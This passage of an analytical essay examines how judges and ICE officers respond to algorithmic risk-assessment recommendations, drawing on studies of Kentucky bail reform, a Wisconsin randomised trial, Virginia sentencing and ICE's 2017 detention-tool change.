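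A recommendation therefore gives the judge information, which improves decisions, but it also moves the threshold, which makes them worse by the standard that the designer and the judge share. The judge's own knowledge no longer changes the decision in some cases where it should. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this loss is so great that any recommendation is worse than none, so they consider having tools withhold some recommendations. The distortion tends to be larger when cases are hard to decide. A judge who is certain about a defendant has no fear of making a mistake, and would override bad advice even if the penalties were enormous.

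McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a cost that applies to every departure from the advice, even one that turns out well. Having to write down a reason is one example. With a flat cost of 0.2, the same judge would have thresholds of 0.20 and 0.30. If this cost is high enough, the judge will follow advice he or she knows is wrong.

All of this assumes that the designer has the right priorities. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if the designer and the overseer weigh mistakes differently, extra adherence to recommendations may bring decisions closer to what the designer wants. That would help if the designer has better priorities than the overseer, but it would make the overseer a weaker check on a designer with worse ones.

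In the earlier case, the tool recommends jail above a risk of 0.25 and the judge's own threshold is 0.5. With c1 and c2 both at 1, an added loss of 1 lowers the judge's threshold to 0.33, which removes two thirds of the range where the judge should override the tool. An added loss of 2 lowers it to 0.25, and the judge stops correcting the tool's priorities altogether. A fairly modest penalty can therefore disable the safeguard even though the judge still has the values the institution wanted.

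### Blame and loss aversion

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a mistake made against advice might feel worse, one of which is blame. A doctor defending against a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, which is harder after ignoring an algorithm that has become the standard. A manager whose new employee performs badly has more to explain if a screening test advised against hiring. People who evaluate judges are supposed to look at the reasoning in their opinions, but they may already know how a case turned out, which can affect how they read that reasoning.

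*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) includes some anecdotes consistent with this view. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how difficult it was to let someone go after a tool had rated them high risk. These cases show that the fear of blame has some basis, but they don't show how often it changes a decision.

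Blame also falls unevenly, because only lenient mistakes come to light. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, blame should make Δ2 large and leave Δ1 close to zero. Judges would then respond strongly to advice to detain and hardly at all to advice to release.

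The other reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. People judge losses and gains against a reference point, and McLaughlin and Spiess suppose that the recommendation sets it. Compared with following the tool, a judge who overrides it loses something if wrong and gains something if right, but the loss counts for more. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the result is the same model, with Δ1 = (λ − 1) × c1 and Δ2 = (λ − 1) × c2. If λ were 2, for illustration, the judge in the table would have thresholds of 0.14 after advice to jail and 0.40 after advice to release.

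Loss aversion therefore predicts that advice to release will also change decisions. It doesn't require an observer, so it could still be the explanation if an experiment removed all blame and found no change in overrides.

The cost view can also apply to a bare risk score, if people treat a high score as advice to be careful. McLaughlin and Spiess allow the added loss to grow with the score. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, however, people who saw a score seemed to reject applicants at lower levels of risk. The cost view can explain this only if they read even a fairly low score as a warning. Most applicants looked safer with a score than without one, so the implied advice should otherwise have been to approve them, and participants should have become more willing to lend.

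### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

Testing this view in the field requires a recommendation to change while the prediction behind it stays the same. This happened in Kentucky in June 2011, and Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used the change to estimate the recommendation's effect.

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, which produced a score from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within a day of the arrest, a court employee phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the score. The judge set bail within minutes. Kentucky bans the commercial bondsmen who post bail for a fee elsewhere, so when a judge required money, defendants who couldn't pay often stayed in jail.

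A law meant to reduce the number of people behind bars took effect on 8 June 2011. From then on, judges received a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The method for calculating the risk score stayed the same.

The cutoff reflected the legislature's priorities more than anything in the risk scores. The legislature was asking judges to accept far more risk than they had been. Around 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without requiring money in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges were already doing would have applied to scores below 4, instead of below 14.

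Albright reasons that if recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, this one should have had no effect, because judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations change the consequences of a mistake, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed about as common for high-risk ones.

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she left those offences out to keep the mix of cases comparable.

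Her first comparison is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in lenient decisions for high-risk cases from the change for low- and moderate-risk cases. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all defendants' cases alike, such as a general concern about crowded jails. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent. The rise came as soon as the law took effect, and there was no similar rise in high-risk cases. One weakness is that the period before the law is less than three months, because Kentucky had revised the scoring in March.

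The second comparison concerns borderline cases. Someone with a score of 13 is about as risky as someone with a 14, but only the first came with a recommendation. After the law, lenient decisions were 12.7 percentage points more common just below this line than just above it. Some of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" below the line and "high" above it, and because people just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But these differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of people with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

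### Correcting for judges who had not used the scores

The law also required discussion of the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been hearing the level for the first time, so part of the 6.2 points could be a response to the word "moderate" rather than the recommendation.

To estimate how many, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions across that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who were new to the levels reacted to them like everyone else, judges must already have been using them in 7.9 / 9.9, or about 80 percent, of cases. At the line between moderate and high risk, this means that

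effect of recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of label

The label's effect cannot be negative, assuming that the word "high" never makes judges more lenient. It cannot be more than 8.1 points, because 80 percent of a larger effect would exceed the whole 6.5-point gap from before the law. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent for borderline cases. The 50 percent figure covers everyone at low or moderate risk, so this range is not a correction of it. A March 2024 version of Albright's paper put the effect for borderline cases at 50 percent too.

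The range is less certain than it looks, because it was calculated as if the 80 percent were exact. That figure comes from two gaps that are not reliably different from each other, and one of them was measured over a few months. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

A simpler check is more persuasive. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours with a risk score of 0, meaning they had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge does not need a tool to see that such people are low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66 percent.

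Kentucky's levels, like COMPAS scores, only ranked people, so even these judges could reasonably have taken the legislature's recommendation as a sign that the danger was smaller than it seemed. The data cannot rule this out, because nobody asked the judges for their estimates of the danger before and after June 2011.

### Why advice to release could work

Kentucky's shift was towards leniency, which the simplest account of blame doesn't easily explain. If wrongly jailing someone is almost never visible, a judge has little to fear from jailing a defendant whom the tool says to release. Δ1 would then be near zero, and the advice should have had little effect.

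Albright's own model avoids this problem by reducing the loss from mistakes made with advice, rather than adding a loss to mistakes made against it. A judge who releases someone on the state's recommendation has cover, because the judge can blame the legislature if the person commits a crime. With c1 at 1 and c2 at 3, cover worth 1 reduces the loss from a harmful release to 2 and raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.33. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Loss aversion could also explain the shift, but cover explains it without assuming a psychological bias.

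The leniency in Kentucky also shows that the direction of the influence depends on who sets the cutoff. Judges who fear visible mistakes will tend to be too cautious by their own standards, and a recommendation to release, by shielding them from blame, could bring them closer to what they think is right. A legislature with different aims could have used the same scores to recommend money bail for anyone with more than a point or two. The evidence from Kentucky can't show how well that would have worked. If uneven blame for the two kinds of mistake matters as much as it seems to, advice to be harsh might have influenced judges even more.

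### Whether the judges were obeying a law

The recommendation came from a statute, which judges are supposed to follow. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant without requiring money and "shall release" a moderate-risk defendant on the same terms, with extra conditions to consider. On its face this is a command, so judges may have complied out of duty, with little influence from the tool or concern about blame.

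But the command left judges a great deal of discretion. The 2011 text did not mention the tool, and a judge could disagree with a score and find that the defendant was a flight risk. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) reports that judges who required cash had to explain why, but according to Albright, a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

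Judges often used that discretion. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* found that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and so overruled the default about two thirds of the time. If judges thought the default was a binding order, they were disobeying it on a large scale. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Many of those newly excused from paying would presumably have found the money anyway.

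This weakens the objection but does not refute it. A sense of duty could have swayed only some judges in some cases and still produced a 15-point rise. It would also explain why high-risk cases stayed the same, since the legal duty did not cover them. The legal duty and the recommendation began on the same day for the same defendants, so no comparison within Kentucky can separate their effects.

The objection matters most for tools that no legislature backs. Albright's account of cover requires someone else to blame, and staff at a hospital using a vendor's software, or at a bank using its own, may not be able to shift much of the blame. The Kentucky figures are best read as the effect of a recommendation backed by a state's authority. But whether the judges were seeking cover or doing their duty makes little difference to the question of whether overseers absorb a tool's priorities, because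 neither motive required them to agree with the legislature about how much risk to accept.

### A changed incentive or a changed value

Albright writes in an undated abstract that algorithms affect decisions "through preferences as well as predictions", but the April 2025 version of the paper refers to incentives. McLaughlin and Spiess also call their subject "recommendation-dependent preferences". Economists often use "preference" for whatever guides a choice besides beliefs, so the term can cover a judge's worry about the next election. Absorption is narrower than a change in preferences in this sense, because it requires a lasting change in how the judge weighs liberty against safety.

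By that standard, the evidence from Kentucky mostly counts against absorption. A judge who had come to care more about liberty should have become more lenient with high-risk defendants too, at least those near the cutoff, but decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed. Judges were willing to be lenient in some of these cases, since 16 percent of people with a score of 14 were already getting lenient bail. Judges could have absorbed a narrower principle, that moderate-risk people should not have to pay, but this looks more like learning a rule than reweighing two harms.

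The timing also doesn't fit absorption, which should start slowly and grow as judges get used to the tool. In Kentucky, lenient decisions jumped at once. Megan Stevenson studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases, and both faded as judges returned to their old habits.

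The erosion doesn't clearly support the incentive view either, because the recommendation was still there, along with whatever protection from blame it gave judges. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose after the law, so judges may have begun to doubt that pointing to the legislature would protect them. Or they may have noticed that nothing happened to colleagues who ignored the advice. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit a change in incentives better than a change in values.

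Researchers can also study moments when the pressure on overseers changes and the tool does not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges around competitive partisan elections. Judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Because the shift was so brief, it was not a change in the judges' values in any useful sense. In ordinary times, these judges were far from obedient. The paper's appendix, which covers 55 judges and 38,953 cases, shows that 67 percent of defendants got out before trial despite a recommendation to detain them.

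The election result is good evidence of an incentive, but not necessarily of a penalty for defying a tool. Any judge might fear a crime by a released defendant more during a campaign, and the defendants whom a tool marks for detention are the ones most likely to commit one. To isolate the tool's effect, a court could give judges recommendations in a random half of cases of similar risk, while showing them the risk level in every case. If an approaching election makes judges harsher only when the tool recommends detention, they are afraid of contradicting it, but if it makes them harsher by the same amount in both halves, they are afraid of news coverage of crimes by people they release.

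Kentucky's data end with the advice still in place, so they cannot show whether any of the change would have lasted without it. A court could test this by withdrawing the advice from some judges, still showing them the risk levels, and asking them in confidence how likely each defendant was to get into trouble. Ideally, the test would include both judges who had used the tool for a month and judges who had used it for years, because judges who first follow a tool to protect themselves might eventually come to believe in its recommendations.

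## The view that overseers keep their own judgement

The typical judge in Kentucky overruled the state's bail recommendation more often than not, and judges elsewhere often override their tools too. On the independence view, these overrides are a sign that overseers still decide for themselves how much each kind of mistake matters. They can use the tool and still be independent. A judge who releases a defendant because a score shows he is safer than he looks is as independent as one who never reads the score.

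There is a strong case for this view. Most judges have spent decades forming opinions about punishment and liberty before they see a risk score, and a number on a form is a small influence by comparison. If risk tools changed judges' priorities, courts that adopted them should look clearly different afterwards, but the better studies find mostly small differences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and that this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. They cite frequent overrides and a tool in Virginia whose influence shrank over the years.

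Some of the evidence in their review conflicts with this view. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of courts and agencies that adopted risk tools. Incarceration fell, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but in a court that jails 50 percent of defendants, it would lower the rate to about 39 percent. If the figure were right, it would be hard to say that judges carry on as before. However, Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as at serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak overall. A court that adopts a risk tool may already have decided to jail fewer people, in which case a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count the whole change in policy as an effect of the tool.

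### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Random assignment avoids this problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of a risk tool's effect on real court decisions. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with other considerations and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires only a signed promise to return. The judge therefore receives a recommendation based on a threshold that someone else set.

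Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published early results covering 1,891 people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the same data. The data cover about 40 percent of all the cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method, ahead of the final analysis.

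Both papers mostly refer to "the judge", and Ben-Michael and colleagues say that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the PSA, although they sometimes write of judges in the plural. The safest reading is that the trial studied one judge, or very few. Although the 1,891 cases are good evidence of how that judge worked, they provide almost no evidence of how other judges would work.

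These figures come from the counts that Imai and colleagues published:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but the judge usually did what the PSA would have recommended even without seeing the printout. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement therefore didn't come from following the tool, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it that way. The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed, so the extra agreement must have come from changes in both directions, with roughly 3 percent of cases moving to cash bail and nearly as many moving to a signature bond.

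When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it in every case would have led to more needless cash bail. They find that the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better than always following the PSA if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. At lower ratios, they can't tell which was better.

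Some of the judge's lenient overrides may have come from a lower estimate of the risk, rather than a different view of how much risk to accept. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that the PSA helped the judge choose the right recommendations to override.

### What the trial could have detected

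In the trial's main result, seeing the PSA made no detectable difference to the judge's error rates. Nobody can observe which cash bails were needless, but random assignment makes the share of harmless people about the same in both groups, so a group with more harmless people on signature bonds must have fewer needless cash bails.

By this method, the table implies 1.1 points fewer harmful releases with the PSA and 0.7 points fewer needless cash bails, a little under 2 points fewer mistakes in total. The standard error of that total is about 3.7 points, so a simple comparison of this size would reliably detect only a change of around 10 points or more, which would be a very large effect for a printout to have. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the details of each case, which may narrow the uncertainty, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. Still, they could easily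 have missed a modest improvement or decline.

Equal error rates can also hide a change in how a judge weighs errors. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and makes 220 harmful releases and 120 needless cash bails. With a lower threshold for cash bail, the same judge might make 190 and 150. The total is 340 both times, although the judge has become more cautious. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the two kinds of mistake separately, which would expose a big shift, but their trial could not reliably detect a change of 3 percentage points in each.

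The bail rate is a better measure. The judge in this example would impose cash bail on 60 more people, a rise of 6 points, which a trial of this size would probably detect. The actual rise was 0.4 points, so seeing the PSA did not make the Dane County judge much more cautious in general.

The PSA may have affected women and men differently. With the PSA, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 percent, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72 percent. The PSA doesn't take gender into account, so if the effect was real, the judge was using its output differently for women and men. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, but with only 400 women in the data, the difference could well be due to chance.

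On the question of absorption, the design is limited less by its size than by its use of the same judge for both groups of cases. If months of reading PSA printouts had changed how the judge weighed a needless cash bail against a new crime, that change would have affected the odd-numbered cases too, and the two groups would still have looked alike. Both papers assume that a PSA printout in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another, and Imai and colleagues report evidence consistent with this. But comparing the groups can't rule out a gradual change in the judge's values that affects both equally. To rule that out, researchers would need decisions from before the trial, or from judges who never used the PSA. The trial is good evidence that a printout has little immediate effect on how cautious this judge was overall, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a judge's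 values change with years of use.

### Leniency towards young people in Virginia

Virginia has a much longer record and a clearer clash of values. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. The state's sentencing commission built a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the front page of the sentencing worksheets had a ticked box recommending "Alternative Punishment", which usually meant probation.

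Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the algorithm. Defendants just above the risk cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. But judges followed the algorithm's recommendation for alternative punishment in only 44 percent of cases. They also became harsher towards people it had not recommended for alternative punishment, so overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, although the state had wanted to reduce it.

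Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more earlier spells in prison or jail added only 9. Judges, however, were more lenient with young defendants. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid prison and jail than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. This was true even among defendants the tool rated too risky for alternative punishment, although only 16 percent of that group received it. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, whereas the actual increase was 4 points.

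This looks like a value that judges defended. Courts have long treated young people as less to blame for what they do, and judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people, which Stevenson and Doleac read as mercy. They built their own risk model and found no sign that judges departed from the tool because they had noticed risks it missed. A judge who gave alternative punishment without the tick was going outside the guidelines and had to explain why in writing, so the effort of departing from the advice can't account for the pattern.

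However, nobody recorded how risky the judges thought these defendants were. A judge who expects a 20-year-old to grow out of crime may be underestimating the risk rather than choosing to be lenient despite it. The sentences also may not always have reflected the judge's own values, because almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors had helped negotiate the sentence in many of those. And the judges resisted the tool only partially, since young defendants fared somewhat worse after it was introduced.

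The same discretion also worked against Black defendants. When the tool did not recommend alternative punishment, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant it to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. In the courts that seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' after its introduction. A count of overrides does not distinguish sparing a white defendant whom the tool rated risky from sparing a 19-year-old out of mercy.

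Judges also used the tool less as time went on. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. Judges seem more likely to have lost interest in the tool than to have absorbed its priorities. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty wore off or that judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. Absorption could also have shrunk the jump, because a judge who had come to share the tool's priorities would no longer need a tick to be lenient with low-risk people. But then low-risk people should have kept getting alternative punishment, and the share who did fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later.

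Virginia designed its separate tool for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, yet the tool lowered average sentences for rape by about 24 percent. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected them from blame if a lenient sentence went wrong. If that explains the drop, the tool may have changed the judges' sentences without changing their values.

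### Overrides that were no better than chance

Judges can properly consider youth and blame when sentencing, but the law in one large mid-Atlantic city tells bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this restriction to distinguish between overrides due to a different threshold and those due to a different forecast.

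Suppose the tool recommends releasing 90 out of 100 defendants and a judge releases 80. Angelova and colleagues compare the judge's 80 with the 80 whom the tool rates safest. If the judge is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order, these are the same people. If more of the judge's 80 get into trouble, the judge must be ranking defendants worse than the tool does. The city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could use the results of more lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

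Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the tool.

If these judges had only been applying their own thresholds to the tool's forecasts, there would have been no gap, so most of them were doing something else when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people. In a survey, they also gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the stronger judges did. A judge who decided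 by flipping a coin would often override the tool without defending any value, and many of these overrides seem closer to that than to considered disagreement.

Under this method, however, some kinds of compassion would look like incompetence. A judge who released young defendants out of mercy, as many in Virginia seem to have done, would end up with more missed court dates and new arrests than the tool at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law forbids such considerations at bail, and that their results are similar across defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges. This makes mercy an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, though judges sometimes consider things the law tells them to ignore.

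The successful 10 percent are good evidence that people can improve on a tool. They reported paying more attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the tool did not consider, and they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. But they improved on the tool by forecasting better. They were correcting its facts, like a child welfare worker who rejects a score because it rests on wrong data. They were also spread evenly across strict and lenient judges, so skill at spotting risk was largely unrelated to how a judge weighed the two mistakes. A court that picked its best forecasters as overseers would therefore have no particular reason to expect them to notice that a tool's threshold was wrong.

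### Pennsylvania judges who ignored their tool

Pruss, who had argued in 2021 that risk tools push sentencing towards crime prevention, later interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about how they used theirs (*Ghosting the Machine*, 2023). Nearly all ignored the tool. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. The state sentencing commission's own analysis also found no effect.

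These judges were unlikely to absorb the tool's priorities, because it showed them very little. The tool calculated a score from 0 to 18 but didn't display it. If the score was low or high, the words "Additional Information" appeared on the sentencing form, as a suggestion that the judge order a background report on the defendant. Otherwise the form said "NA". The judges already had habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half didn't find them useful. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation was. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

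Some of the judges objected to risk tools on principle. About half worried that a formula leaves out a defendant's humanity, and others worried about racial bias. One said at the start of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Another refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks to wait for a report that a computer had suggested. But most judges first said that the tool was no use to them, and usually raised these concerns later, when Pruss asked about them. Even judges who were enthusiastic about other risk tools ignored this one. Pruss concludes that the main causes were organisational, including poor training and the way the commission had redesigned the tool.

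Values had the most influence during the redesign. An earlier version would have shown judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The commission removed this after more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions, many of which warned of racial bias. So activists, lawyers and academics had contested the tool's priorities before any judge used it, and the version judges received was too bland to be worth resisting. The judges' indifference is poor evidence of how they would respond to a tool that gave a clear recommendation in every case.

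The judges in this study are probably not typical, since only 17 percent of those Pruss approached took part. She thinks they knew more about risk tools than most judges, which would mean that other judges use the tools even less. The sample may also overstate the proportion of judges who object on principle.

### Citing the score when it helps

Judges who do read the risk scores can still choose which ones to act on. Selective adherence means following a tool when it agrees with what one already believed and ignoring it otherwise. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found many instances of this in interviews with 27 judges from four large urban courts, who made up 44 percent of the judges handling pretrial hearings there.

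One of the judges, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, dismissed high scores when she thought they exaggerated the danger, as with a 62-year-old charged with having a tenth of a gram of crack. She also dismissed low scores in cases involving extended magazines, which let a gun hold more ammunition. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a man's low score and order the man's detention because of the weapon. Many of the judges used their own moral views of particular charges to decide which scores deserved attention.

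These judges had clearly kept their own values while using the tool. In a sense, this is the independence view in its purest form, since the judges decide cases by their own values and cite the score when it supports them. But this is a weak check on the tool. Judge Garcia might well catch a tool that was too lenient about guns, but she would have no reason to question one that was too harsh on people with guns, because its scores would match her own views.

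Because blame falls mostly on lenient mistakes, judges also found it easier to override scores toward harsher decisions. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, but they sometimes used them to justify lenient ones. Judge Hall admitted to using low scores to defend releases that a victim opposed, much as judges in Kentucky could point to the legislature. The judge's values and the fear of blame shape both kinds of decision, so the independence view and the cost view can both be true of the same person.

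Some of the judges also used scores as cognitive shortcuts, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no sign that judges treat tools this way. Judge Brown said he liked to work out why a score was high before agreeing with it, but he described jumping straight to the number when a hearing began before he had time to read the file. These hearings typically last about five minutes. Overrides may be common on average but still rare at the end of a long list of cases, when a tired judge is least likely to notice that something is wrong.

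Interviews can't detect influence that the people interviewed didn't notice, which Green and Chen suspected in their loan experiment. Selective adherence also gives a tool's designers some influence even over judges who never change their minds. If the designers lower the cutoff for a high score, judges who want to detain someone will more often have a high score to cite, and judges who want to release that person will more often have one to explain away.

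## What officers did when a detention tool stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and detains people it wants to deport, changed its detention tool to stop it from recommending release for anyone. Officers using the tool could still release people, so their decisions before and after that day are a field test of whether human reviewers catch a change in a tool's priorities.

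ICE officers have less independence than judges because they work for the agency that owns the tool and answer to supervisors there, much as bank or hospital employees do.

### From points to a recommendation

ICE piloted the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2012 and introduced it nationally in January 2013. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, explain that the Obama administration wanted it to limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to flee. The tool uses database records and an interview to add up points for danger to the public and for flight risk, and rates each as low, medium or high.

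A grid then turns each pair of ratings into a recommendation. At first it had four options: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond (a money deposit), release under supervision, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The law requires ICE to detain some people regardless of their risk, including those with certain convictions. For many others, regulations require a case-by-case decision. The officer must agree or disagree with the recommendation and explain any disagreement. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

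ICE made the tool harsher by changing the points, the cutoffs between ratings and the grid. Koulish and Evans count nineteen changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016. In February 2015, ICE removed bond from the possible recommendations. It also began giving fourteen points for flight risk to anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after January 2014. Community ties, such as a stable address or a spouse who was a citizen, could take off at most five points, leaving a score of nine, which was still "high". The rating therefore reflected a policy about recent arrivals more than a forecast of whether they would flee.

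ICE said it removed the tool's option to recommend release in 2017 to align the tool with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). An ICE spokesman quoted in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* pointed out that officers always make the final decision. This is the usual argument for human oversight, and it can be checked in this case.

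### Releases fell by half

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the change cut releases, including releases on bond, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. He used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before a sudden change with those just after it. ICE's arrests and its officers' attitudes were also shifting in 2017, but there was no obvious reason for either to change overnight. A sudden drop in releases on 5 June therefore probably came from something ICE did that day.

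However, ICE made at least two other changes that day. It made the tool refer cases to supervisors two thirds less often, and it changed the flight-risk scores. After the changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the new recommendations. Officers who detained more people in July may have been responding to the scores, because they believed these people were more likely to flee. Kentucky's bail reform was a cleaner test in this respect because its scoring stayed the same.

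Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and recommendations to detain almost never. To preserve the old balance between detention and release, they would have had to override detention recommendations much more often, since the tool now recommended detention for many more people, but they did so only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, so the second layer of human review undid some of the first layer's corrections. Hausman knows of no other setting in which people virtually never override a tool's recommendation to detain, and the judges described earlier regularly overrode such recommendations.

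After the tool stopped recommending release, officers still released people, but only at about half the earlier rate. Human review therefore made a difference for some people.

### New York became harsher before the tool did

Records from ICE's New York office show more of what happened before June 2017. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued ICE after the agency failed to answer a request for the records. Hausman analysed them in *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) for a later lawsuit against ICE. The table covers people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. The figures for early 2017 are his totals minus the figures for earlier years.

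| Period | Cases | Tool recommended release | Office released or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 (37%) | 85 (56%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 215 (65%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 30 (24%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 32 (21%) |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0 | 12 (4%) |

In early 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 of these people, but the office released or offered bond to only 32. It must have overridden at least 116 of the recommendations, or 78 percent, compared with at least 43 percent in 2016. The New York office had therefore become much harsher towards low-risk people while the tool was still recommending their release.

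Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found a similar pattern month by month. The president had issued his order in January 2017, and in February the homeland security secretary had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Among people rated a low danger, the override rate rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May. It fell quickly in June, but ICE had changed the tool's recommendations to match officers' decisions, so the drop doesn't show that officers had come to accept the earlier recommendations.

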